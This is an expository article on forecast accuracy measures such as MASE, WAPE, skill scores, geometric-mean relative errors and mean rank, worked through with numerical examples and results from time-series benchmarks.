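### What a MASE of 1 means

MASE divides a model's error on the test data by the naive forecast's error on the training data, so a MASE above 1 does not necessarily mean that the model did worse than the naive forecast on the test data. For the same reason, the seasonal naive forecast's own MASE need not be 1, according to *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026). Some papers do not make this clear. *Zeus* (2026), which presents a time-series foundation model, defines MASE as the model's MAE divided by the seasonal naive forecast's MAE, without saying that the second figure comes from the training data.

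The two errors may also cover different horizons. If the scale uses one-step changes and the model forecasts many steps ahead, MASE will often be well above 1. On a random walk with normally distributed steps, the expected error grows with the square root of the horizon, so the best possible forecast has an expected MASE of 1 at one step ahead and 4 at sixteen steps ahead. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this makes MASE values from datasets with different horizons incomparable. The scale can instead be computed from naive forecasts over the same horizon as the model's, but they warn that this is more complicated and can make the result harder to interpret.

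Managers also find MASE harder to understand than a percentage. Hewamalage and colleagues say this is why MASE is used mostly in research, and that practitioners generally prefer WAPE to MAPE.

### Where scaling breaks down

**Flat histories.** If all the training values are equal, the scale is zero and MASE is undefined. Nearly flat histories are worse because they give a number that looks valid. Suppose a spare part sold only one unit in 24 months, around the middle of the period. Two of the 23 month-to-month changes have size 1 and the rest are 0, so the scale is 0.087, and a forecast that misses by one unit has a scaled error of 11.5.

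When the scale is zero, *Hopformer* leaves MASE undefined, while *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator. As with MAPE, such a constant can turn a small miss into an enormous error.

Benchmark designers can also screen the data. Shchur and colleagues checked that near-zero scales do not occur in their tasks. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks. Its designers flagged any series whose five most common values made up at least half of its observations. This rule would also catch most intermittent demand, although reviewers could keep a flagged series.

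A series with a structural break may have changed by about 1 unit a month for years and then jumped from 100 to 150 just after the forecast origin. A model that forecasts 110 is closer than the naive forecast of 100, but its MASE is 40. If the other 99 series in the dataset each have a MASE of 0.8, this one raises the average to 1.19.

**Trends.** Some analysts divide errors by the mean of the training data. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise* (2019) explains that this works if the level is stable, but that on a trending series the result may change dramatically as new data arrive. Suppose sales grow by 10 units a month for five years, from 10 to 600. Their mean is 305, so an error of 30 in the following year is 9.8% of the historical mean but only 4.5% of that year's average sales. Scaling by one-month changes avoids this problem because they are always 10. Changes over 12 months are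 also constant, at 120, so the same error of 30 gives a MASE of 3 when scaled by one-month changes and 0.25 when scaled by 12-month changes.

Hyndman and Koehler scaled errors by the average one-step change. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a period of 12 for monthly data or 4 for quarterly data as more appropriate for seasonal series. In the quarterly example above, scaling by the average one-step change of 9.7 would lower the model's MASE from 1.5 to 0.31.

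The choice of period can also change which model wins. For example, we can add a second series whose typical change is 4 over both one quarter and four quarters. One model misses by 2 on the seasonal series and by 6 on the other, while a rival misses by 4 on both. The first model has the lower average scaled error with a period of 4 (1.25 against 1.5), but the rival does with a period of 1 (0.71 against 0.85).

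The choice of period is more debatable for daily and hourly data. *Hopformer* uses a period of 7 for daily data and 24 for hourly data, but an hourly series may also have a weekly cycle of 168 hours. If two software packages use different periods, they will give the same forecasts different scores. *TW3Cast* guarded against such differences by using GIFT-Eval's official evaluation code and first reproducing a published model's results to three decimals.

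Published formulas are not always reliable. The MASE formula in *It's TIME* computes the scale over the forecast horizon instead of the training data, which would be impossible for a 12-month forecast with a 12-month season. *TIMERSI* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which used TIME's official evaluation code, gives the usual formula based on past data.

### Which series each measure favours

| Measure | Divides errors by | Series with the most influence |
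|---|---|---|
| MAE | Nothing | Those with the largest errors in raw units, usually the biggest |
| MAPE | Each actual value | Those with very small actual values |
| Pooled WAPE or WQL | The dataset's total | The same as for MAE |
| WAPE averaged over series | Each series' total in the test period | Those with large errors for their size, often small and erratic |
| MASE or SQL | Each series' average past change | Those with large errors compared with their past changes |

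A series' size has no direct effect on MASE. Model X has errors of 50 on the large series and 2 on the small one, while model Y has errors of 100 and 1. If the large series changed by an average of 50 a month in the training data and the small one by 2, X has the lower mean MASE, 1.0 against 1.25. If the large series changed by 200 a month instead, Y has the lower mean, 0.5 against 0.625.

Pooled WAPE is usually the better choice for a warehouse that counts everything in boxes. MASE makes more sense for a benchmark meant to measure how well a model forecasts series in general, because a few large series could largely determine the pooled WAPE.

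Most benchmarks use MASE for single-number forecasts. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, used a version of MAPE, but the benchmark's users now report MASE. Measures for quantile forecasts vary more. *t0* (2026), which presents another foundation model, describes how GIFT-Eval sums the quantile losses over all the series in a dataset and divides by the sum of the actual values. Series with large values therefore dominate GIFT-Eval's quantile measure within a dataset, but not its MASE.

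TIME also divides quantile losses by the size of the outcomes, but it does so separately for each variable and forecast window and then averages the results. This stops series with large values from dominating the average, but gives more weight to windows where the actual values are small.

Shchur and colleagues chose SQL as the main quantile measure for *fev-bench* because it extends MASE and, like MASE, does not depend on the scale of the series. They also cite the M4 and M5 competitions, which used equivalent measures, and report WAPE and WQL as supplements. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) reports MASE together with scaled or weighted quantile loss.

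Liu and colleagues compare 32 entries on *fev-bench* by all four measures. They use public results from October 2026 and their own system, in which a coding agent adapts the inputs and outputs of a forecasting model. The table shows the skill scores of six entries in percent. Higher is better, and the seasonal naive forecast has a score of 0.

| Model | MASE | WAPE | SQL | WQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
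| TimesFM-3 | 37.8 | 41.7 | 49.0 | 53.3 |
| TiRex | 30.0 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| TabPFN-TS | 29.8 | 34.9 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| AutoARIMA | 11.6 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| AutoTheta | 11.0 | 13.8 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| AutoETS | 2.3 | 4.3 | −26.8 | −27.0 |

The top eight entries are in the same order on all four measures. Further down, TabPFN-TS rises from fourteenth on MASE to tenth on WAPE, and AutoTheta overtakes AutoARIMA. Scoring quantiles instead of single-number forecasts affects some models more. AutoETS, an automatic version of exponential smoothing, beats the seasonal naive forecast on MASE and WAPE but is far worse on both quantile measures.

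MASE and WAPE agree closely partly because of how *fev-bench* computes skill scores. It divides each model's error on a task by the seasonal naive forecast's error on that task. If the task has one series and one forecast window, the scale appears in both errors and cancels, so MASE and WAPE must give the same result. They can differ only on tasks with several series or windows, and the choice between them could change a ranking within one large dataset much more.

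### The mean or the median

MASE and pooled WAPE use absolute errors, which favour a forecast of the median whatever the denominator. This is a problem for intermittent demand. If a product sells 0, 0, 0 and 5 units, a forecast of zero every time has a total error of 5 and a WAPE of 100%. Forecasting the mean, 1.25, gives a total error of 7.5 and a WAPE of 150%. A shop that followed the lower-error forecast would never stock the product.

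Squared errors reverse this result, with totals of 25 for the zero forecast and 18.75 for the mean. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore recommend squared errors for such data. The M5 competition used a scaled version, the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE). It divides the mean squared error by the mean squared one-step change in the training data, then takes the square root.

Even on other data, a forecast can have a good MASE and still miss what the user cares about. Qiao and colleagues show a TimesFM 2.5 forecast with a MASE of 0.66 that misses the series' distinct spikes. They found that foundation models tend to produce nearly flat forecasts for highly variable series, and that these can still score well.

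Dividing errors by a series' past changes does not alter its best forecast, because the scale is fixed before the forecast begins, but dividing by the outcomes can. WAPE for one series at a single time point is the absolute percentage error, so averaging it over many series brings back MAPE's bias toward low forecasts. For values spread evenly between 10 and 50, the best forecast is 22.4 with one test point and 26.2 with two independent test points, and it approaches the median of 30 as the test period grows. Pooling over many series has the same effect as a longer test period, because no single outcome then changes the denominator much.

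The choice of measure also affects whether a comparison is fair. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score models by MAE when the proposed model was trained on absolute errors and its competitors on squared errors. Dividing by a better scale would not fix this, since the competitors would still be forecasting the mean.

Shchur and colleagues warn that a task's objective becomes unclear when it combines error measures that are minimized by different forecasts. MASE and quantile loss are compatible because a model can submit its 0.5 quantile, the median, as its single-number forecast, as *t0* does on GIFT-Eval. If a benchmark also scored squared errors, the model would need to supply a separate forecast of the mean.

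## Percentage difference between models, and how to average it

Scaled errors are comparable between series, but they don't show how good a result is for its task. A MASE of 0.8 may be the lowest error on one task and the highest on another. Analysts therefore often compare the models on each task first and then average the comparisons. If a model's error on a task is e, and the error of the model that serves as the base is b, the percentage difference is

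D = 100 × (e − b) / b

The ratio e / b is the relative error. An error of 0.9 against a base of 1.2 gives a relative error of 0.75 and a percentage difference of −25%.

The percentage difference can be calculated relative to a fixed baseline or to the best model on each task. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, used the best model. To find out when one model trained on many series beats separate models for each series, they simulated data from known processes, usually 1,000 datasets per scenario, and averaged the errors over the datasets. In one scenario, where each value depends on the three before it, a model of exactly that form had the lowest average sMAPE, 17.47%, and a recurrent neural network had 18.04%. The network's percentage difference is 100 × (18.04 − 17.47) / 17.47 = 3.26%.

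In the small table of three models and four datasets, the differences from the best model are as follows.

| Dataset | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +350% | +400% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | +11% | +22% |
| 3 | 0% | +11% | +22% |
| 4 | +140% | 0% | +80% |
| Mean | +122.5% | +105.6% | +31.1% |

C's clear lead depends on which other models are in the pool. Suppose we add a fourth model with an error of 0.2 on dataset 4 and 3.0 on the rest. It becomes the base on dataset 4, where B is now 400% worse and C 800% worse. B's mean rises to 205.6% and C's to 211.1%, so B overtakes C although neither model's errors have changed. A fixed baseline avoids this problem.

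### Percent and percentage points

When the error is itself a percentage, the difference between two errors can be expressed in percentage points or as a relative percentage. The neural network's sMAPE is 0.57 percentage points higher than the best model's, or 3.26% higher in relative terms. If a paper reports that a new model improves a MAPE of 20% by 5%, the new MAPE could be 19% or 15%.

Percentage differences also depend on whether the error measure squares the errors. A model with a 10% lower mean squared error has a 5.1% lower root mean squared error, because the square root of 0.9 is 0.949. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) reports mean percentage changes in squared error and notes that the scaled root mean squared error changes by about half as much. In one of its comparisons, the squared error falls by 1.26% while the absolute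 error rises by 1.81%. The paper also reports MASE because a percentage change against a fixed forecaster doesn't measure how hard the series is to forecast.

Rounding can also affect the percentage difference. The MASE differences that Hewamalage and colleagues published match those calculated from errors rounded to two decimals. Errors of 0.54 and 0.53 give a difference of 1.89%, but the unrounded errors could differ by anything from almost zero to 3.8%.

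### The difference of averages and the average of differences

With several datasets, an analyst can average each model's errors and compare the two averages, or compare the models on each dataset and average the percentage differences. The two methods can give very different results. In the small table, A's average error is 1.275 and C's is 1.05, so A's average is 21.4% higher. But A's percentage differences from C on the four datasets are +350%, −18%, −18% and +33%, which average +86.7%.

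Botchkarev (2018), in *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*, points out that Hyndman and Koehler's classification of error measures makes a similar distinction. It separates measures that average the ratios of individual errors from measures that divide one average by another.

In the M4 competition of 2018, the organizers averaged each method's sMAPE and MASE over all 100,000 series, then divided each average by that of the baseline, a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. The mean of the two ratios was the overall weighted average (OWA). The winner had an sMAPE of 11.374 against the baseline's 13.564, and a MASE of 1.536 against 1.912. The ratios are 0.839 and 0.803, which gives an OWA of 0.821, or 17.9% below the baseline.

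Because the organizers divided only after averaging, a series with zero baseline error caused no division by zero. Comparing averages is also consistent in both directions. If A's average is 21.4% above C's, then C's is 17.6% below A's, and both figures describe the same ratio. However, tasks with large errors dominate, because the ratio of two averages is a weighted mean of the relative errors, with each task's weight proportional to the base model's error on it.

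However, the OWA's last step is an arithmetic mean of two ratios, so a different baseline would change the relative weights of sMAPE and MASE. This could in principle change the order of two methods with close scores.

### Why the arithmetic mean favours the base

Averaging percentage differences gives every task the same weight, whatever the size of its errors, but the arithmetic mean can favor a different model depending on which one is the base. With B as the base, C's differences on the four datasets are −80%, +10%, +10% and +80%. Their mean is +5%, so C appears slightly worse than B. If C is the base instead, B's differences are +400%, −9%, −9% and −44%, with a mean of +84%, so B appears much worse than C.

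An error can fall by at most 100% but can rise without limit. If a model halves the base model's error on one task (−50%) and doubles it on another (+100%), its mean difference is +25%, even though the two changes cancel when multiplied (0.5 × 2 = 1).

This always favours the base. For any set of positive ratios, the mean of the ratios multiplied by the mean of their reciprocals is at least 1. Two models can therefore each have a higher mean error relative to the other, as B and C do, but they can never each have a lower one. In their 2016 review, Davydenko and Fildes warn of a reversal in which B looks superior with A as the benchmark and A looks superior with B as the benchmark. With only two methods that reversal is impossible, and any contradiction makes each method look worse when the other is the benchmark.

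Authors therefore give their own model an advantage when they use it as the base and report how much worse its competitors are. C's authors could use a table to report that, on average, B's errors are 84% higher than C's, while B's authors could use the same table to report that C's errors are 5% higher than B's.

### Logarithms make the two directions cancel

The logarithm of a ratio changes only its sign when the ratio is turned upside down:

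ln(e / b) = −ln(b / e)

The logarithm of the relative error is −0.693 when an error is halved and +0.693 when it is doubled, so the two average to zero. For C against B, the relative errors are 0.2, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.8, and their logarithms are −1.609, 0.095, 0.095 and 0.588. The mean logarithm is −0.208. Its exponential, 0.812, is the geometric mean of the relative errors, so C's errors are typically 18.8% lower than B's. With C as the base, the mean logarithm is +0.208 and the geometric mean is 1.231, so B's errors are typically 23.1% higher than C's. The two results agree because 1 / 1.231 = 0.812.

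The order of any number of models is also independent of the baseline. Let a model have errors e₁, …, eₙ on n tasks, and let the baseline have errors b₁, …, bₙ. The geometric mean of the relative errors is

(e₁/b₁ × … × eₙ/bₙ)^(1/n) = (e₁ × … × eₙ)^(1/n) / (b₁ × … × bₙ)^(1/n)

Because the denominator is the same for every model, changing the baseline multiplies all the models' scores by one constant, which leaves their order and ratios unchanged. Forecasters usually credit this argument to Fleming and Wallace, who applied it to computer benchmark results in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986).

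The table below gives the mean percentage differences in the small table for each choice of baseline.

| Baseline | Averaging | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arithmetic | 0% | −6.3% | −14.6% |
| B | Arithmetic | +27.5% | 0% | +5.0% |
| C | Arithmetic | +86.7% | +84.3% | 0% |
| A | Geometric | 0% | −13.1% | −29.4% |
| B | Geometric | +15.0% | 0% | −18.8% |
| C | Geometric | +41.6% | +23.1% | 0% |

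The geometric mean gives the order C, B, A whichever model is the baseline. The arithmetic mean puts B first when B is the baseline and C first otherwise.

In an extended 2014 version of their paper, Davydenko and Fildes write that only the geometric mean guarantees this independence, and that a median would not. In the small table, for example, C has the best median relative error when A is the baseline, A does when B is the baseline, and B does when C is the baseline.

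### The skill score

Benchmarks often subtract the geometric mean from one, so that higher is better. The result is the skill score:

S = 1 − exp((ln r₁ + … + ln rₙ) / n)

Here r₁, …, rₙ are the model's relative errors against the baseline. In the small table, with B as the baseline, C has a skill score of 18.8% and A has −15.0%.

The percentage difference between two models is calculated from the ratio of their errors, not by subtracting their skill scores. In Liu and colleagues' results, the MASE skill scores of TimesFM-3 (37.8%) and TiRex (30.0%) are 7.8 points apart, but TimesFM-3's errors were typically 1 − 62.2 / 70.0 = 11.1% lower than TiRex's. The same gap in points is a larger percentage difference when the scores are higher. Going from a skill score of 10% to 20% reduces the error by 11%, while going from 80% to 90% halves it.

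*fev-bench* replaces missing results with the baseline's error, so a model that crashes on a task gets a relative error of 1 on that task. This lowers the model's score if it would have beaten the baseline and raises it if it would have done worse.

Shchur and colleagues also clip the relative errors before averaging, replacing any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01 and any above 100 with 100. This limits the score to between −99 and 0.99, although they describe it as ranging from minus infinity to 1.

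Clipping is useful because a geometric mean is sensitive to errors near zero. Suppose a model matches the baseline on 99 of 100 tasks, and its error on the other is a millionth of the baseline's. Its skill score is 12.9% without clipping and 4.5% with it. If its error on that task is exactly zero, the unclipped score is 100% regardless of the other 99 tasks. If only the baseline's error is zero, the unclipped score is negative infinity, and if both errors are zero, the ratio is undefined.

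With few tasks, one ratio can decide the result even after clipping. A model that equals the baseline on three tasks and has a ratio of 0.01 on the fourth gets a skill score of 68%. C's lead over B in the small table also comes from dataset 1 alone. Without it, C's errors are typically 30% higher than B's.

Clipping can make the order of the models depend on the baseline again, as Shchur and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if model X has errors of 0.001 and 2 on two tasks, and model Y has errors of 0.01 and 1, the order depends on the baseline's errors. If those are 1 and 1, clipping raises X's first ratio to 0.01, the same as Y's, and Y scores higher, with a skill score of 90% against 86%. If they are 0.1 and 1, no ratio needs clipping, and X scores higher, with 86% against 68%.

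*WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) scored models on 37,665 tasks built from simulations of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks. It used the same clipped formula with two baselines, first a naive forecast and then a linear regression. All scores were lower with the regression, which is harder to beat, but the order of the models did not change. Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort fell from 72.5% to 63.1%, and t0-gamma, the best of the time-series foundation models, fell from 64.5% to 51.1%.

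Without clipping, we could calculate the second set of scores from the first. The regression's skill score against the naive forecast is 26.2%, so its errors are typically 73.8% of the naive forecast's, and we would divide every model's geometric mean by 0.738. For the foundation model TS-ICL, this turns a score of 61.3% into 47.6%, but the published score is 45.3%. Clipping is the only step in the formula that could cause such a gap, so it appears to have lowered this score by about two points. The effect is small, but larger than some of the gaps between neighbouring models.

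Baseline independence holds only for models compared on the same tasks. In half of the *WHATIF-BENCH* tasks, outside influences on the series take values that have occurred before, and in the other half they go beyond anything in the history. Against the naive forecast, every model's skill score is much lower on the second half, and the regression's falls from 49.0% to −6.7%. Ashok and colleagues found that when the regression is the baseline, this drop mostly disappears for the foundation models, because the regression gets worse too. A skill score of 50% on one group of tasks and 30% on another may therefore reflect a change in the baseline as much as a change in the model.

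The geometric mean over tasks also doesn't correct an average within a task that one series has distorted. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) describes a group of 47 electricity series in which one almost constant series, of Danish hydropower output, raised the mean MASE of two neural models to around a million, although their results on the other series were unremarkable. If that group were one task and the baseline had a mean MASE near 1, clipping would reduce the relative error from about a million to 100, which is still a severe penalty for one series.

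### Did the managers improve the forecasts?

Davydenko and Fildes's 2013 study shows how much the choice of average can matter to a company. Their data covered 412 household and personal care products from a European manufacturer, from March 2004 to July 2007. In each of 6,882 cases, software produced a forecast for the next month, which the company's experts could then change. They changed 4,779 of the forecasts (69%), 3,394 upward and 1,385 downward. On average, the upward changes raised the forecast by about half and the downward ones cut it by about a quarter.

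To judge whether the changes helped, Davydenko and Fildes first considered MASE. They showed that when every forecast has the same horizon, averaging scaled errors over all forecasts gives the arithmetic mean of the series' MASE values, weighted by the number of forecasts in each series. If MASE is 1/2 on one series and 2 on another, with equal numbers of forecasts, the mean is 1.25 and the naive benchmark appears better. They concluded that MASE overrates the benchmark, because doubling an error raises the mean by twice as much as halving it lowers the mean.

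This is another reason not to read a MASE of 1 as a tie with the naive forecast. It is a weaker objection to ranking methods by MASE, because the scales are fixed and the ranking depends only on a weighted sum of absolute errors.

Their replacement is the average relative MAE, or AvgRelMAE. For each series i, the analyst divides the method's MAE by the benchmark's MAE over the same test periods to get rᵢ. With nᵢ forecasts for series i,

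AvgRelMAE = exp((n₁ ln r₁ + … + nₘ ln rₘ) / (n₁ + … + nₘ))

The weights give less influence to series with few forecasts, whose ratios are less reliable. Suppose one product has 30 forecasts and a ratio of 0.8, while another has 10 forecasts and a ratio of 1.5. The weighted geometric mean is 0.94, an improvement of 6%. Without the weights it would be 1.10.

The analyst can also trim the weighted logarithms, for example by dropping the highest and lowest 5%. Unlike percentage errors, the logarithms had a fairly symmetric distribution in these data, and trimming changed the overall result only from 0.90 to 0.89.

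When a series has an MAE of zero, Davydenko and Fildes argue that the analyst can replace the zero with a small number such as 0.001, because no real forecasting task has an expected error of zero. The analyst then trims enough to remove the extreme ratios that result. If more than about 30% of the MAEs are zero, they advise counting the series that improved instead of averaging.

The table below shows their results as percentage differences in error between the experts' forecasts and the software's. Negative values mean that the experts reduced the error.

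| Measure | Upward changes | Downward changes | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | +58% | −36% | +19% |
| Median absolute percentage error | −19% | −28% | −20% |
| MAE divided by mean sales, averaged over products | +14% | −27% | +3% |
| MASE | 0% | −26% | −6% |
| AvgRelMAE | −4% | −29% | −10% |

By all five measures, the downward changes improved accuracy. For the upward changes, the results range from a 58% increase in error to a 19% reduction. A manager relying on MAPE would tell the experts to stop raising forecasts, while one relying on the median would encourage them to continue.

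MAPE rates the upward changes so poorly because their worst failures occurred when sales turned out low. If the experts raise a forecast from 100 to 200 and only 50 units sell, the percentage error rises from 100% to 300%. If 200 units sell, it falls from 50% to zero. The mistake adds 200 percentage points and the success removes only 50, although each changes the error by 100 units. Davydenko and Fildes found that, within most series, raising the forecast helped most when sales were high and lowering it helped most when they were low. MAPE therefore underrates upward changes and overrates downward ones.

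For MASE and the ratio to mean sales, a few short series had very small denominators, which produced extreme values. For all changes together, trimming 5% of the values turned the 3% increase in the ratio to mean sales into a 6% reduction.

A simple count supports the more favourable result. The experts' changes brought the forecast closer to actual sales in 57% of cases. The share was 66% for downward changes but only 54% for upward ones, which fits the small gain of 4% that AvgRelMAE shows for upward changes.

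### What the geometric mean does not estimate

The geometric mean does not estimate expected loss, the average cost of a model's errors. Suppose the four datasets in the small table are four warehouses, and each unit of error costs the same in all of them. C's total error is 4.2 and B's is 4.0, so B's errors cost less, although C's geometric mean is 18.8% lower. The geometric mean falls by the same proportion when an error drops from 0.2 to 0.1 as when one drops from 1.8 to 0.9, although the second reduction saves nine times as much.

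The geometric mean also favours models with erratic results. If a model's relative errors are 0.5 and 1.5 on two tasks, their arithmetic mean is 1, but their geometric mean is 0.87. The model gets a skill score of 13%, while a model that equals the baseline on both tasks gets zero.

The effect is stronger when an analyst takes the geometric mean over individual forecasts. Davydenko and Fildes give an example with two methods whose errors have the same variance. The first has normally distributed errors, while the second has many small errors and a few very large ones. Their root mean squared errors are equal, but the geometric mean of the relative errors is 0.69, which makes the second method look 31% better. When they reduced the variance of the normal errors from 3 to 2.5, the first method was better on squared error, but the second still looked 24% better on the geometric mean. On absolute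 error the second method is better in both cases, by about 20% and 13%, so by that measure the geometric mean ranks the methods correctly but exaggerates the difference.

This is why AvgRelMAE averages the absolute errors within each series before taking logarithms. With one forecast per series it would have the same bias, but Davydenko and Fildes found in experiments that the bias becomes negligible with more than four. Within a series, the measure reflects the size of the errors as MAE does.

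Across series, it still measures a typical proportional change, not the change in total error. The 10% improvement at the manufacturer does not mean that the total absolute error, in units, fell by 10%. If the experts improved the forecasts for many small products and worsened those for a few large ones, the total could have risen.

A company that can add up its errors should therefore compare the totals, whose ratio doesn't depend on the baseline either. If a benchmark's tasks have no common unit, its designers can take the geometric mean of relative errors, which gives equal proportional changes the same weight on every task. They can also take the arithmetic mean of scaled errors, which Corani and colleagues prefer for selecting models.

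## Mean rank and its dependence on the models compared

Averages of scaled or relative errors depend on how large the errors are. Mean rank, a model's average position over the tasks, uses only their order. Tied models share the average of the places they occupy, so a model's rank on a task is

rank = 1 + (number of models with a lower error) + ½ × (number of other models with the same error)

If four models have errors of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0, their ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.

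The ranks of M models on a task add up to M(M + 1) / 2, so the mean ranks of all M models must average (M + 1) / 2. Readers can use this to check a published table. The *BOOM leaderboard*, for a benchmark of computer monitoring data, lists 14 models whose mean ranks average the expected 7.5. The main results table in *GIFT-Eval* lists 18 models whose mean ranks average 10.4 instead of 9.5, because the ranks also include three models that the paper leaves out of the table for readability.

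Analysts use mean rank because it needs no common scale. They can average the ranks even if one task has errors in megawatts and another in dollars. Squaring all the errors on a task or dividing them by a baseline's error doesn't change the ranks, so analysts have fewer choices to justify.

One extreme error also can't dominate a mean rank. The two neural models whose mean MASE reached about a million because of one Danish hydropower series would just have taken the last two places on that task. *GIFT-Eval* uses mean rank to keep any single dataset from skewing the outcome. However, a tiny difference between two models counts as much as a huge one.

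The M-competition and its successor, M3, also ranked the competing methods. Hyndman and Koehler left rankings out of their 2006 review of accuracy measures because rankings depend on the number of methods compared and don't show how large the errors are.

### Win rate and Elo ratings

Mean rank and win rate contain the same information. On a task with M models, each model has M − 1 rivals. If a tie counts as half a win and half a loss, its wins and losses add up to M − 1. Its rank is one plus its losses, so its wins equal M − rank. Averaging over tasks and dividing by the number of rivals gives

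win rate = (M − mean rank) / (M − 1)

In the small table of three models and four datasets, A has a mean rank of 1.75, so its win rate is (3 − 1.75) / 2 = 62.5%. B's is 50% and C's is 37.5%. Shchur and colleagues interpret the win rate as the probability that a model has a lower error than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task, which makes it easier to read than a mean rank. In *GIFT-Eval*, the neural network PatchTST has the best mean rank, 5.72 among 21 models, which is a win rate of 76.4%.

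Some authors instead use "win rate" for the share of tasks on which a model comes first. In the small table, A comes first on half the datasets and B and C on a quarter each, although B has a higher win rate than C as the term is used here. In *GIFT-Eval*, another neural network, Crossformer, comes first on 16 of the 97 tasks, more than any other model, while PatchTST comes first on only 10. PatchTST still has the better mean rank, so Crossformer must have placed lower on many of the other tasks.

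First places are also split among similar models. Three sizes of the foundation model Moirai came first on 12, 8 and 5 tasks, and a single Moirai entry might have led the count. Synthefy labels its count of first places "Top-Performer", which avoids the ambiguous name.

Elo ratings express each model's strength as a number of points. They look like an alternative to mean rank, but when every model has a result on every task, they put the models in the same order. The underlying Bradley–Terry model gives each forecasting model i a positive strength pᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

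pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of this strength, plus a constant. The usual way to fit the strengths, maximum likelihood, makes each model's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. With n tasks, this means

wins of model i = n × (sum of pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ) over all rivals j)

If model X is stronger than model Y, X's term in the sum is larger than Y's against any third model. In the match between the two, X's term is above one half and Y's is below it. X's total is therefore larger, so the stronger model always has more wins, a higher win rate and a better mean rank. In the small table, A's fitted rating is about 60 points above B's, which is about 60 points above C's.

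The two orders can differ if some models lack results on some tasks, because the Bradley–Terry model adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents. They can also differ if the analyst updates the ratings after each comparison, as in chess, because the result then depends on the sequence of comparisons. *Distance from the Best*, part of the documentation for the model-ranking package evaluma, describes Elo as measuring how often a model wins head to head. Without such sequential updates, Elo and mean rank give the same order on a complete table of errors, so reporting both adds nothing to the ranking.

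### How other models change the order

A model's mean rank is one plus the sum of the shares of tasks on which each other model beats it. In the small table, B beats A on one of the four datasets and C beats A on two, so A's mean rank is 1 + 0.25 + 0.50 = 1.75. Adding a model to the comparison raises each existing model's mean rank by between 0 and 1, and the increase may differ between models.

Suppose we add two models to the table. Model D has errors of 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.1 on the four datasets, and model E has errors of 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2. Neither beats B on any dataset, but both beat A on dataset 4. The ranks are now as follows.

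| Dataset | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean rank | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.75 | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| Mean rank without D and E | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 | – | – |

A and B have swapped places, although their errors are the same as before and A still beats B on three of the four datasets. If only D had been added, they would have tied at a mean rank of 2.00. The order of their win rates also reverses, from 62.5% for A and 50% for B to 68.75% for A and 75% for B, as does the order of their Elo ratings. The arithmetic and geometric mean errors of A, B and C do not change.

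The win rates of all three original models rose because D and E are weak, but no model's mean rank improved. Adding models can raise or lower a win rate but can never improve a mean rank.

A's developers could now regain first place by adding a worse version of A to the comparison. A version with errors 5% higher than A's would have an error of 0.945 on each of the first three datasets and 2.52 on the fourth. It would never beat A but would beat B on three datasets, so B's mean rank would rise to 2.75 while A's stayed at 2.25.

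This can happen unintentionally. Papers often include several sizes of the authors' own model, and a smaller version tends to do well and badly on the same tasks as the larger one. The larger version therefore rarely loses to the smaller one, while rivals with other strengths lose to it more often. In *GIFT-Eval*, PatchTST's mean rank is only 0.27 places better than that of the largest Moirai. Adding another Moirai variant that never beat the largest one, but beat PatchTST on more than 27% of the tasks, would reverse their order.

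### Reversals on 108 datasets

*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates such reversals with real results. The paper covers time-series classification, in which a model assigns a whole series to a category instead of forecasting it. It uses the published accuracies of 24 classifiers on 108 datasets from the UCR archive, the field's standard collection.

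They first compared DrCIF, which uses features of intervals within a series, with InceptionTime, a deep neural network. When the pool included ResNet, a weaker neural network, InceptionTime had the better mean rank. When they replaced ResNet with STSF, a weaker interval method, DrCIF had the better mean rank. Each ranked better than the other when the pool included a weaker method of its own type.

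Next they compared DrCIF with TS-CHIEF, which combines many decision trees. They simulated a weakened variant of each by taking a weighted average of its accuracies and those of a much weaker classifier, Catch22. TS-CHIEF ranked above DrCIF when the pool included the weakened TS-CHIEF, but below it when the pool included the weakened DrCIF instead. Both swaps also changed whether the difference between the two leaders was statistically significant.

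These examples were chosen to show that reversals are possible, so we can't infer from them how often reversals happen in practice. The models in them also have close mean ranks, but papers that claim a new best model often base that claim on equally small gaps.

The head-to-head counts that Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues publish for five classifiers contain another example. ROCKET beats H-InceptionTime on 51 datasets, loses on 49 and ties on 8, and its mean accuracy is slightly higher, at 85.24% against 85.16%. The table below shows how often each of these two loses to every rival, with a tie counted as half a loss.

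| Rival | Losses of ROCKET | Losses of H-InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET | 68 | 66 |
| Each other | 53 | 55 |
| InceptionTime | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| ResNet | 35.5 | 33 |
| Total | 203 | 200.5 |
| Mean rank | 2.88 | 2.86 |

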